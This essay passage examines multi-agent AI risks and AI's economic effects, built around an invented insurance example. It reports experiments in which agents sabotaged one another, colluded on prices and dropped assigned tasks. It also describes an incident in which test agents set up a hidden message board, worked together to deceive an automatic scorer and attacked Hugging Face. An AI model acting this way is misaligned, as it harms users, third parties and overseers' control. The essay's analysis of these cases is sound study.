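In the insurance example, an agent might check the surveyors' booking system constantly after a hailstorm to get its customer an early appointment. If all 10,000 agents checked 30 times a second, the system would receive 300,000 requests a second and probably stop working. If each agent checked once a minute, it would receive about 167 a second. The booking system's operator could impose that limit without knowing anything about the models.

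Agents can also waste resources by talking to each other. Shapira and colleagues told two agents to reply to each of the other's messages with a comment and a further question. The exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes. That is roughly the length of a short novel and took a trivial amount of computation, but nothing in the setup would have ended the exchange. The researchers ran the experiment after a false alarm in which two agents seemed to be stuck in an endless conversation, but a person had been prompting them every few messages. Apparent interaction between agents may therefore have a human cause.

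The stakes are higher when several agents compete for something only one of them can have. Anthropic started three copies of the same model and told each to translate the same program into a different programming language. At first, the copies had no information about one another. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes with each model.

With every model tested, the agents soon treated one another's changes as deliberate obstruction and began sabotaging one another. They disabled other agents' accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly shut down competing programs, and disguised their own code as another agent's. With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce, while most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one agent locking the others out or did not end. Mythos-class agents often locked the others out before agreeing to a truce, so greater capability did not simply bring restraint.

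Some truces also left users without the work they had asked for. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents held a performance contest between the three programming languages, and the losers abandoned their assigned tasks. The agent working in Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour its own version.

The agents in this experiment had extensive control over the machine it ran on. Separate insurers would not normally give each other's agents such power, so the experiment is more relevant to several agents inside one company. But agents from different companies can also come into conflict, even when they follow their instructions faithfully. Hammond and colleagues make the same point about alignment, noting that agents that serve their own users well may still clash if the users' interests diverge.

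### Collusion among competitors' agents

In a *Bertrand game*, several firms sell the same product and customers buy from the cheapest. Each firm can gain by undercutting the others as long as the price exceeds its costs, so competition should push the price down to about cost. Anthropic had between three and eight agents play such a game. All paid the same wholesale price, and each was to maximise its own profit.

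The agents began to collude almost immediately when they had a private channel, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When the experimenters removed every direct channel, the agents used a public list of offers to match one another's prices to the penny, which Anthropic also regards as collusion.

The evidence from the private channel is stronger because the agents stated their agreement in words. Matching prices alone could result from competition, since firms with identical costs may all charge just above cost. To tell collusion from competition by prices, an investigator needs to know how far they exceed costs. The article gives no price levels for this experiment and no number of runs, so it does not establish how much buyers would lose or how often.

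Similar agents do not always help each other. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each player gains by betraying the others, but everyone does badly if all betray. When the agents played this game repeatedly, they settled on the same strategy and all betrayed at the same time, and their rewards collapsed.

The claims agents in the invented example might make offers for cars that are beyond repair, though they do not set premiums. If each agent can see other insurers' offers and lowers its own whenever they pay less, payouts could fall across the industry while every insurer's records show that it pays the going rate. A supervisor who compared insurers only with one another would miss the fall. To find it, she would have to compare the offers with the price of a similar car.

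### Cooperation that nobody planned

Cooperation between agents can be valuable. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same instruction to search 15 open-source software projects for vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could exploit). Each agent had its own virtual computer and access to a shared forum. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which were valid and new. For comparison, other agents each searched an assigned part of the code alone.

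With Mythos Preview, the cooperating agents found 266 vulnerabilities using 27 million tokens (about ten per million), and the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million (about three per million). But the independent agents had to stay within the core code, and roughly half of the 266 were outside it. Within the core code, the two methods seemed to find a similar number of vulnerabilities per token. Each method found vulnerabilities that the other missed, and only 12 appeared in both sets of results. The experimenters had planned the forum and the reviews, but the cooperating agents built shared tools and began to specialise on their own initiative.

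Shapira and colleagues observed agents cooperating with less planning. A researcher separately asked two agents to move a file. One refused and the other complied. Their owner later reminded both to check their email, and each posted a summary of its recent work in a shared chat. The agent that had refused warned the other that the requests looked like manipulation, and they agreed on a more cautious policy.

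The same two agents also received an email from someone who claimed to be their real owner and said that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Both agents correctly rejected the claim, but they checked it by asking the account that the sender said was stolen, and they treated their agreement with each other as further confirmation. If the account had really been stolen, both would have made the same mistake.

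### One owner: the Hugging Face incident

The largest known case of unplanned cooperation among agents happened in July 2026, during OpenAI's internal tests of its models' hacking ability. The company had started tens of thousands of agents, each with its own task, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate on an improvised message board. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models and datasets.

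Many of these agents faced tasks that were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents therefore had separate tasks but a common obstacle, the automatic scorer, and they worked together on ways to deceive it. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly hoped to learn how the scorer worked.

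Within a few hours of the first message, more than 50 agents had joined the board. One agent came to coordinate much of the work. The investigators selected 30 agents at random and found that nine had received tasks from it, directly or through others. Some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own chance of success but would give the group information. The investigators judged that the agents together achieved things that even a long-running single agent of similar ability probably could not have.

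During the main phase of the attack, 533 agents were active on the board, and over 90% of them quickly joined in. They acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but cited helping the group as a reason to take part. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* adds that there is currently no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the others.

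The 90% figure applies only to agents already using the board, a small minority of those the company had started. The growth in numbers also doesn't measure the branching ratio, because the agents gathered at a common meeting place and the company launched further groups on 10 and 11 July.

The conditions were also unusual. OpenAI had switched off certain safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and much of the activity came from a research model that it did not intend to release. In rare cases during training, agents had already used improvised channels to work together, and the training had reinforced this. OpenAI later estimated, using a test it designed itself after the incident, that the instructions and controls in its products could reduce the tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

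Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI's offices for six days and took no payment from the company. OpenAI gave them over a thousand unredacted transcripts but could remove non-public information from their published account. They report that, apart from the redactions they mention, the company removed nothing important to their conclusions.

All of these agents had one owner. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026) covers such cases in a separate chapter, under the heading "singular governance". A single owner can stop every agent and collect every record if it notices the problem. During an earlier run in June, OpenAI's staff saw signs that agents were using an improvised message board, but advised that there was no need to stop the test. The company detected the later suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the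 attack had ended. It could then contain the agents and use its own logs to reconstruct what they had done.

### Many owners: the flash crash of 2010

Automated traders with many owners contributed to the *flash crash* of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. Staff of the CFTC and the SEC, the federal regulators of futures and shares, investigated the crash. According to their summary, reprinted in the blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010), the main indices were already more than 4% below the previous day's close when they suddenly fell a further 5–6%.

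Mother Jones (2010) quotes the regulators' account of how the 2010 flash crash began. A large investment firm had started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, whose value follows an index of 500 large American companies. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. There were too few other buyers, so high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, began trading the contracts back and forth with one another.

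FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that in about 15 seconds these firms traded over 27,000 contracts, 49% of the total volume, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. A program that sells in proportion to volume responds to such trading by selling faster, as if the market could absorb more, even if hardly anyone is buying contracts to hold. Meanwhile, other traders bought the cheap futures and sold the corresponding shares, which spread the fall to the stock market.

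Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) conclude in *The Flash Crash* that high-frequency traders contributed to the crash but did not cause it. Using records of individual transactions, they also found that these firms did not change their trading pattern when prices fell. A program can therefore contribute to a collapse while behaving as usual, and a test that looked only for unusual behaviour would miss its contribution.

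Prices and volumes were enough to connect the traders, without a message board or a common purpose. The 10,000 invented claims agents are more like these traders than like OpenAI's agents, because no single owner can stop them all. An exchange can halt trading for everyone at once, whoever owns the programs, but the insurers have no equivalent way to stop all their agents. A claims director who suspected a cascade could disconnect her own agent, but she would need the other companies' cooperation to find out where the error had started.

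## From faster tasks to the output of firms and economies

Even if the 10,000 hypothetical claims agents never failed together or misled one another, customers might not get their money much sooner, because a claim passes through many steps and an agent speeds up only some of them.

### The bottleneck formula

Suppose a typical claim takes 20 days to settle. The insurer's office staff spend five of those days reading the documents, checking the policy and estimating the loss. For the other 15, the claim waits for a surveyor, a garage or a manager's approval. An AI agent that does the office work twice as fast reduces the total to 17.5 days, and one that does it ten times as fast reduces it to 15.5.

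In general, if a share s of the work becomes k times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

times faster. Here s is 0.25, so doubling the speed gives about 1.14 and a tenfold speed-up about 1.29. Even an agent that finished its part instantly would make the whole only 1/(1 − s), or 1.33, times faster. Computer engineers call this relationship Amdahl's law.

In practice, the rest of the work may change too. If the agents order more surveys than the staff did, and the remaining steps take 10% longer as a result, the tenfold speed-up reduces the total only to 17 days. But if the insurer also lets customers film minor damage instead of waiting for a surveyor, that might save more days than the agents did.

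Settling more claims each month can be harder than settling a single claim faster. If the insurer's surveyors were already fully booked and its office staff cannot do surveys, it settles no more claims than before, however fast the AI agent reads. Output grows only if the staff can spend the time they save on the steps that limit how many claims are settled.

### Measuring the bottleneck in software

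Software is a good place to look for this effect because programmers' tools record each step. A programmer writes lines of code, saves related changes as a *commit*, asks colleagues to review changes in a *pull request*, and eventually publishes a new version, called a *release*.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the dominant platform for sharing code. They compared each developer's output before and after adopting an AI tool with that of a similarly active developer exactly one year earlier, because a comparison group from the same year might have included people who used AI privately.

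The coding tools came in three generations: autocomplete that suggests code as the developer types, agents that edit code while the developer watches, and agents that work alone on an assigned task. Developers who used all three made 180% more commits, but worked on only 50% more projects and published 30% more releases.

To explain why the gains shrink, Demirer and colleagues use a more flexible version of the bottleneck formula. If one step produces A times as much while human effort at the next step stays the same, the next step's output grows by a factor of

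[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here θ is the weight of the earlier step's output, and σ, the *elasticity of substitution*, measures how easily that output can replace human effort. At σ = 0.5 the expression becomes the bottleneck formula, with θ as s and A as k. A lower σ means a tighter bottleneck. The values that best fit the autocomplete data are about 0.75 for θ and 0.25 for σ. With these values, even an unlimited supply of code would raise the next step's output by only 59%.

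| Output | Autocomplete: measured gain | Autocomplete: gain from the formula | All three generations: measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | (starting value) | 1,630% |
| Files changed | 51% | 54% | 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 30% | 180% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 19% | 150% |
| Projects | 14% | 13% | 50% |
| Releases | 10% | 9% | 30% |

The formula reproduces the overall decline, but this is weak support for its exact form because it has two adjustable values and only five gains to match. The agents' gains in files, commits and pull requests were larger than the formula predicts from their gains in lines of code. This is probably because agents also help with these later steps, which would mean the bottleneck moves towards the end of the process as the tools improve.

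Developers may also adopt a tool just before a busy period, which would exaggerate its effect. To check for this, Demirer and colleagues looked at Docker, a popular programming tool without AI. Its adopters made 23% more commits in the long run, compared with 109% more for developers who started using supervised agents. A busy period could therefore explain part of the AI gain, but probably not most of it. The figure for releases is less certain, since it covers only developers who had published releases before and excludes any contribution from agents that work alone.

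App store data suggest a bottleneck outside the developers' own work. Apple's store received between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. But the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly the same, and the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%.

Demirer and colleagues cannot tell whether the additional apps are poor or users have no more time to find and try them. If users' attention is the limit, one developer who publishes more apps may still gain users, but when all developers do so, they mostly take users from one another. Neither a test of a coding agent nor the records of a single software company would reveal that limit.

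### What happened when one company doubled its target

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double completed pull requests per person within a year. The company paid for AI coding tools and did not restrict their use, so its results are more likely to be an upper bound than an industry average.

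The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Other company-wide changes may have caused part of this increase, so He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same in those months. Their preferred estimate is that AI made developers' output 1.46 times as large at April 2026 levels of use.

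Two stricter methods put the average gain after adoption at only about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with practice. The gain was 44% in projects that the company had started since 2022, and 12% in older ones, which was not statistically significant.

Meanwhile, the bottleneck shifted to code review. The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%.

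The company thus increased its output partly by checking less of it by hand. The share of changes that developers had to undo did not rise, and AI-written changes were not followed by an unusual number of repairs. This is encouraging, but these measures do not capture service failures or code that gradually becomes harder to maintain. The company's spending on AI tools per pull request also rose more than tenfold between July 2025 and April 2026. Comparing AI users with their colleagues would miss some of the drawbacks, because both groups depend on the same reviewers.

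Open-source AI research projects show a smaller change. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers projects from 224 organisations. People continued to review about 80% of pull requests that had no trace of AI, and the review rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for pull requests that did. This gap disappears after weighting by contributor, so a few very active people may account for it.

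### Why more agents need not mean more profit

Surveys give a broader but less precise picture than these software records. In the consultancy McKinsey's August report, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), 40% of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue said they were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22%. The share of respondents who reported any effect of AI on operating profit also stayed flat, at 37%.

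According to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, the survey collected 1,719 responses from 97 countries in May and early June 2026. Only 12% of all respondents were scaling agents in IT, the most common use, and only 3% in manufacturing. A company can therefore count as an adopter even if most of its work hasn't changed, which means a small s in the bottleneck formula.

Agents may be useful even when profit figures are flat. If every insurer saved money on claims and competition forced them all to lower their premiums, customers would gain and profits might not change. An insurer might also install agents mainly because its rivals had. The survey cannot distinguish these cases from a technology that saves little, because it records managers' reports and because profit is a poor measure of how much more a firm produces.

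### From firms to a country: Hulten's theorem

Economists often estimate the effect of a technology on a whole country with *Hulten's theorem*. It states that a small improvement in one part of the economy raises total productivity in proportion to that part's size:

economy-wide productivity gain ≈ affected share of output × average cost saving.

Productivity here means *total factor productivity*, the amount an economy produces from given quantities of labour and capital. If AI cut the cost of producing a tenth of a country's output by 20%, the country's productivity would rise by about 2%.

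Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, used a version of this theorem in a calculation that has framed much of the debate since he published a draft in 2024. He estimated that AI could meaningfully affect only about 4.6% of tasks in the American economy within ten years, and existing studies suggested an average saving of about 14% on those tasks (Fortune, 2024). Multiplying the unrounded figures gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over the decade, or about 0.06% a year.

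Acemoglu also expected the early studies to be too optimistic about harder tasks, where success depends on context and there is no objective outcome to learn from. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) quotes the draft, in which adjusting for this reduced the ten-year gain from 0.71% to less than 0.55%. The post itself calls a gain of 0.71 percentage points a year plausible, which is about ten times Acemoglu's figure.

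Other forecasts were even larger. Walsh's *A new look at the economics of AI* cites a Goldman Sachs prediction that AI would raise global output by 7% over ten years. This number is not directly comparable with a gain in productivity, because total output can also grow when firms invest more. But the multiplication in Acemoglu's method cannot explain most of the difference, because it would give 6% if AI affected a fifth of output and the average saving were 30%.

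One reply to Acemoglu is that his estimate includes savings only on tasks that people already do. If the invented insurers could settle a claim for a few cents, they might sell cover for a single bicycle ride, which would not be worth offering today. A study of existing claims work would not include the value of this new product, and nobody can estimate that value in advance with much confidence.

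The need for complementary investment is another reason for doubt, although it affects the timing of the gains as much as their size. Research on the computers that firms bought between the 1970s and 1990s found that they raised productivity only where firms also reorganised their work, trained people and let more of them make decisions. A study done soon after a firm installs AI may therefore underestimate the gains, and a ten-year forecast may end before the main benefits arrive.

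Hulten's theorem is also designed for small changes. Suppose again that tasks making up a quarter of all costs become ten times cheaper. If those tasks kept a quarter of total spending, output would grow by a factor of 10^0.25, or 1.78. Under the bottleneck formula the factor is 1.29, because the tasks' share of costs falls from 25% to about 3%, and further savings on them then add little. Large changes can therefore raise output by more or less than a simple extrapolation would give, depending on how easily the cheaper work can replace the rest.

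With Acemoglu's numbers, however, the bottleneck formula gives almost the same result as Hulten's theorem. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how many tasks AI will affect, how much it will save on them, and what new tasks will appear.

Later data support the idea that large changes in tasks can have small effects on output. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), which covers about 160,000 developers, estimates that AI writes 29% of new functions in the programming language Python in the United States, but that it has raised developers' quarterly output of shared code by only 3.6%. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten reported no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

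But the same executives expected AI to raise their firms' productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years, about twice the gain Acemoglu had estimated for ten years. His calculation also relied on studies of early tools, and the gains that Demirer and colleagues measured on single tasks grew with each generation of tools. The calculation is still useful for showing how much modest savings on a few tasks would add up to. But its inputs are too old for forecasting the effects of the tools of 2026, and no survey has yet established what should replace them.

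### AI laboratories that use their own models

AI developers are an unusual case because their product can help make its successor, and they use it heavily. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before it introduced its coding tool. In a September 2026 post, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings behind this figure.

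Willison (2026) reproduces a chart published by OpenAI in which the company's daily spending on coding agents for its median researcher rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. This spending reflects how much the researchers use the agents and doesn't show how much more they discover with them. All of these figures come from the companies themselves, and no outsider has confirmed them.

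Anthropic has nevertheless reported no sustained doubling of its overall pace of progress. The bottleneck formula suggests how this could be consistent with the other numbers. The company says its engineers now complete about eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. If writing code took up half of the work and became eight times faster, the work as a whole would become only 1.78 times faster, because researchers would still have to choose experiments, wait for them to run and interpret the results. The actual share of coding in their work is unknown, and more lines of code do not always mean more progress.

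What the simple formula leaves out is *feedback*: a better model speeds up research, which leads to a better model. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when this loop would be strong enough for progress to keep accelerating without any growth in the number of researchers or the amount of computing power. In their model, the condition is

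return to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of better algorithms on capability > 1.

They estimate the return to research at about 1, since algorithms have improved roughly as fast as research effort has grown. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests, and estimate the last factor at 6.5. The middle factor must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point on the index would have to make research about 15% more productive.

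The best available estimate is a productivity gain of about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. It comes from a survey in which engineers at Anthropic said AI made them about four times as productive, and it assumes that the entire gain came from the 16-point improvement between two Anthropic models released more than a year apart. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high, which would put the true value even further below the threshold. They also think the effect per point is growing, so a past average does not rule out an acceleration soon.

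Two of the paper's nine authors call the calibration "very loose" in a note for METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities. They see reasons an acceleration might fade, such as a shortage of data or computing power, but do not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

The speed of progress does not show whether AI improvements are compounding. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a reproduction number for improvements, which works like the branching ratio for failures. Improvements compound when the number is above 1. Progress can be fast while the number is below 1, for example because companies are buying more computers, and the number can pass 1 before anybody notices an acceleration.

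*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds a second feedback loop, in which higher economic output pays for more research. In its simulation, growth becomes explosive within six years if AI fully automates software research and 5% of research in other sectors. This is consistent with the estimate of 9% per point, which describes recent progress rather than fully automated software research. The result depends on how soon such automation arrives and on whether AI takes over the remaining tasks quickly enough to keep them from becoming bottlenecks.

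Even a self-sustaining acceleration might stay within a narrow field. Cunningham and colleagues think that, in the near term, it is more likely for skills whose results a computer can check quickly, such as programming and mathematics, than for the broader abilities on which most economic output depends. Progress could also stall within AI research itself. If a program's total computation is the sum of two necessary processes and AI makes only one of them more efficient, the other soon accounts for almost all of the computation. The hypothetical insurers could therefore receive a much better model every few months while their customers still waited 15 days for surveyors, garages and approvals.

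## How repeated delegation changes institutions

People still do most of the slow work on a claim, so an insurer that wants to pay faster has a reason to delegate that work to the agent too. Each delegation may be sensible by itself, but over the years a series of them can change what staff know how to do, what managers will pay for, and who can still check the agent or refuse an order.

### From assistance to dependence

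Suppose one of the invented insurers starts with 100 assessors, who are claims handlers able to judge a claim from scratch. In the first year, the agent summarises the documents and suggests an amount, but an assessor decides every claim. The assessors change almost none of the suggested amounts on small claims, so in the second year the insurer lets the agent pay small claims without an assessor's approval. In the third year, managers raise the number of larger claims each assessor must complete in a day, because approving a suggested amount takes less time than working one out. Trainees used to learn on the small claims that the agent now handles, so in the fourth year the insurer stops taking trainees. From then on, it doesn't replace assessors who leave.

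The insurer can lose the ability to audit the agent without any manager deciding to give it up, because auditing takes people. Suppose the insurer wants to notice when the agent's error rate on one type of claim rises from 2% to 3%. For an 80% chance of noticing, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, assessors must reassess about 1,400 claims of that type. Checking ten types of claim once a year means reassessing 14,000 claims. If one assessor can carefully reassess 1,000 a year, the audit needs 14 full-time assessors. If a tenth of the assessors leave each year, the insurer has fewer than 14 after 19 years. If a fifth leave each year, this happens after nine years.

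A single insurer could solve this by hiring assessors from a competitor. If most insurers have made the same choices, few assessors are available to hire, and training new ones takes years and requires experienced teachers.

The insurer also loses people who could refuse instructions. An assessor whose manager tells her to reject valid hail claims can object, report it to the insurance supervisor or resign, and a company that needs 100 assessors has to take some account of that. The agent may also refuse certain instructions, but its developer largely determines which ones, for all the insurers that use it.

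A human still signs off every large claim, so little has formally changed. The economists Aghion and Tirole distinguish *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over the decision. Real authority tends to go to whoever has the information. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) argues that an AI system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep formal authority. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) adds that people who receive too many approval requests may start to approve them by rule of thumb. It also warns of a "moral crumple zone", where an organisation keeps a person in the process mainly to take the blame.

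### What researchers have measured

Those two papers offer arguments without measurements. Some of the best direct evidence of *deskilling*, the loss of a skill through lack of practice, comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI tool for spotting growths in the bowel. It looked only at colonoscopies that doctors performed without the tool, and compared those from before and after its introduction. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

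The doctors were experienced, so inexperience does not explain the drop. But the study had no control group, and changes in patients or workload might explain part of the drop. Patients could still be better off overall if the tool is nearly always available. The lost skill matters when the tool fails or when someone has to judge whether its output is right.

Trainees, by contrast, may never acquire the skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library with or without an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, those with the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. Random assignment makes this better evidence of cause and effect than the Polish comparison, but the experiment was small and measured learning over only a single session.

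The clearest case of weaker checking so far is the software company that He and colleagues followed. People there reviewed a shrinking share of changes, yet developers did not have to undo more of them. An organisation can therefore check less for some time without visible harm, which makes the next reduction easier to justify.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies individuals rather than organisations. It searches 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude for signs that the AI might distort people's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Severe cases appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. The study rightly did not count deference alone, because people can follow good advice without losing their independence. The low rate is reassuring about single conversations, but such a count would miss an assessor who approves 60 sound recommendations a day, even if she were losing the ability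 to spot a bad one.

### Why similar industries can end far apart

Whether one insurer delegates depends partly on how many others have. A claims director may hold back at first because she fears the insurance regulator or bad press, then delegate later because she fears that competitors will undercut her premiums. Granovetter (1978) studied decisions of this kind in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, with riots as his main example. In his model, a person's *threshold* is the number or share of others who must act before that person does.

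Suppose each of 100 firms delegates only once a certain number of other firms have, and these thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The firm with threshold 0 delegates first, the firm with threshold 1 follows, then the firm with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 delegate. If the firm with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first firm would still delegate, but no other firm would follow, because each would need at least two others to have delegated. The average threshold would rise only from 49.50 to 49.51, but the number of firms that delegate would fall from 100 to one.

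An observer who saw only the results would probably call the first industry reckless and the second cautious. Granovetter's lesson is that such inferences are unsafe, because nearly identical populations can end far apart. In general, if r(t) is the share that has acted by time t, and F(x) is the share with thresholds of x or less, then

r(t + 1) = F[r(t)],

and the process stops where F(r) = r.

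The effect can also occur when thresholds aren't evenly spaced. Suppose the thresholds in a very large population follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 25%. If the standard deviation is 12 percentage points, the process stops when about 4% have acted, but if it is 12.5 points, the process continues until practically everyone has.

Real managers are less predictable than these firms, and Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, show that this can change the outcome. They simulated groups of 100 with thresholds close to the tipping point. When members followed their thresholds exactly, about a quarter of the groups reached nearly full participation and the rest stalled. When members acted too early or too late about 3% of the time on average, every group reached full participation. Outcomes in groups of ten remained hard to predict.

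One hesitant firm is therefore unlikely to hold back a market of 500 insurers for long, because some manager will eventually delegate early for no good reason. One such firm could make a lasting difference in a small country with ten insurers.

Thresholds are fixed in both models, but delegation can lower them. Once most insurers have stopped training assessors, the remaining assessors are harder to find and more expensive, so a firm that would have preferred to keep its staff has less reason to do so. Macy and Evtushenko also assume that members can reverse a decision as easily as they made it, which is not true of an insurer without assessors.

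### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend this kind of reasoning from firms to whole societies. They argue that humanity could lose control of its future without any AI system seizing power or any sudden jump in what AI can do. Their argument has six premises:

1. The economy, culture and the state broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
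2. People keep these systems on course in two ways: deliberately, for instance by voting or choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems need human work and thought.
3. If the systems need people less, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful results, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so a loss of influence in one can spread to the others.
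6. If all of them drift away from what people want, people could lose the ability to command resources or influence events. In the extreme, they might be unable to secure their own survival.

Labour receives about 60% of American output, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. Most people can buy what they want because somebody needs their work. If AI did that work, the income would go elsewhere unless governments redistributed it, and firms would have less reason to serve ordinary customers. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push firms to replace workers with AI. They also expect firms and workers to stop investing in skills they think AI will soon make unnecessary, as the invented insurer does when it stops taking trainees.

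Culture has needed people too, because ideas could spread only through human minds. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems that write, select and pass on ideas would reduce this dependence on people. Kulveit and colleagues cite an early example, "Sydney", an erratic personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. Press reports and social media posts about it entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of text can now bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. The harm has been small, but the pattern has survived partly because AI models reproduce it easily.

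Finally, states depend on citizens for taxes, administration and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues point to *rentier states*, which rely on income such as oil revenue and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. A government that taxed AI companies and policed the streets with machines might be less responsive for similar reasons.

The fifth premise explains why one system may fail to correct another. Suppose a government taxes the profits from AI and pays every citizen an income. People could then afford to live without working, but the state that supported them would no longer depend on them.

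Much of the argument depends on the third premise, and the historical evidence for it is mixed. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and still is. Pensioners do little paid work in most rich countries, yet politicians court them. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that Norway still needs its workers, and that pensioners live among people who expect to become pensioners themselves. Both replies are plausible, but they also mean that no society has yet tested the premise under the condition that matters, when almost nobody's work is in demand.

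The sixth premise requires more than widespread dependence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that people are permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it. By this standard, the insurer without assessors is dependent but not permanently disempowered, because it could rebuild its staff given some years and money.

### Sudden collapse, slow collapse and stable decline

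An *existential risk* is a possibility of human extinction or of an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI might cause such a catastrophe. On the *decisive* hypothesis, the catastrophe is abrupt, typically because a superintelligent system escapes human control. On the *accumulative* hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society until an event it could once have survived causes a collapse.

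Her main illustration is a thought experiment set in 2040, in which manipulation, insecure devices, surveillance, mass unemployment and lost rights make one another worse. It shows how this could happen but includes no estimate of how likely it is. On a much smaller scale, the invented insurers might cope with a faulty update when each had 100 assessors but fail to cope with the same update ten years later.

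Gradual disempowerment is also slow, but it can happen without a collapse. Kulveit and colleagues describe a version in which people are richer than ever while their share of influence shrinks. That loss of influence would not show up in crisis statistics.

Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) explain in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* why tests of the AI would not give one either. They argue that once people, organisations and other AI systems adapt to an agent, good performance becomes "an equilibrium property of the coupled system" rather than of the agent alone. An *equilibrium* is a pattern of behaviour that persists because everyone's conduct suits everyone else's. Several equilibria may be possible, some much worse than others.

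They imagine a hospital where senior radiologists lose practice, junior ones learn from the AI's annotations, and the AI learns from diagnoses that both groups have merely confirmed. Something similar could happen in claims handling. Suppose an agent misjudges 4% of claims and assessors catch three quarters of the errors, so the insurer settles 1% of claims wrongly. Later, a better agent misjudges only 2%, but the assessors are out of practice and catch only a quarter of the errors, so the insurer settles 1.5% wrongly. A test of the agent would show that its error rate had halved, and the insurer's records would show that staff agreed with it more often than before.

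### Objections and replies

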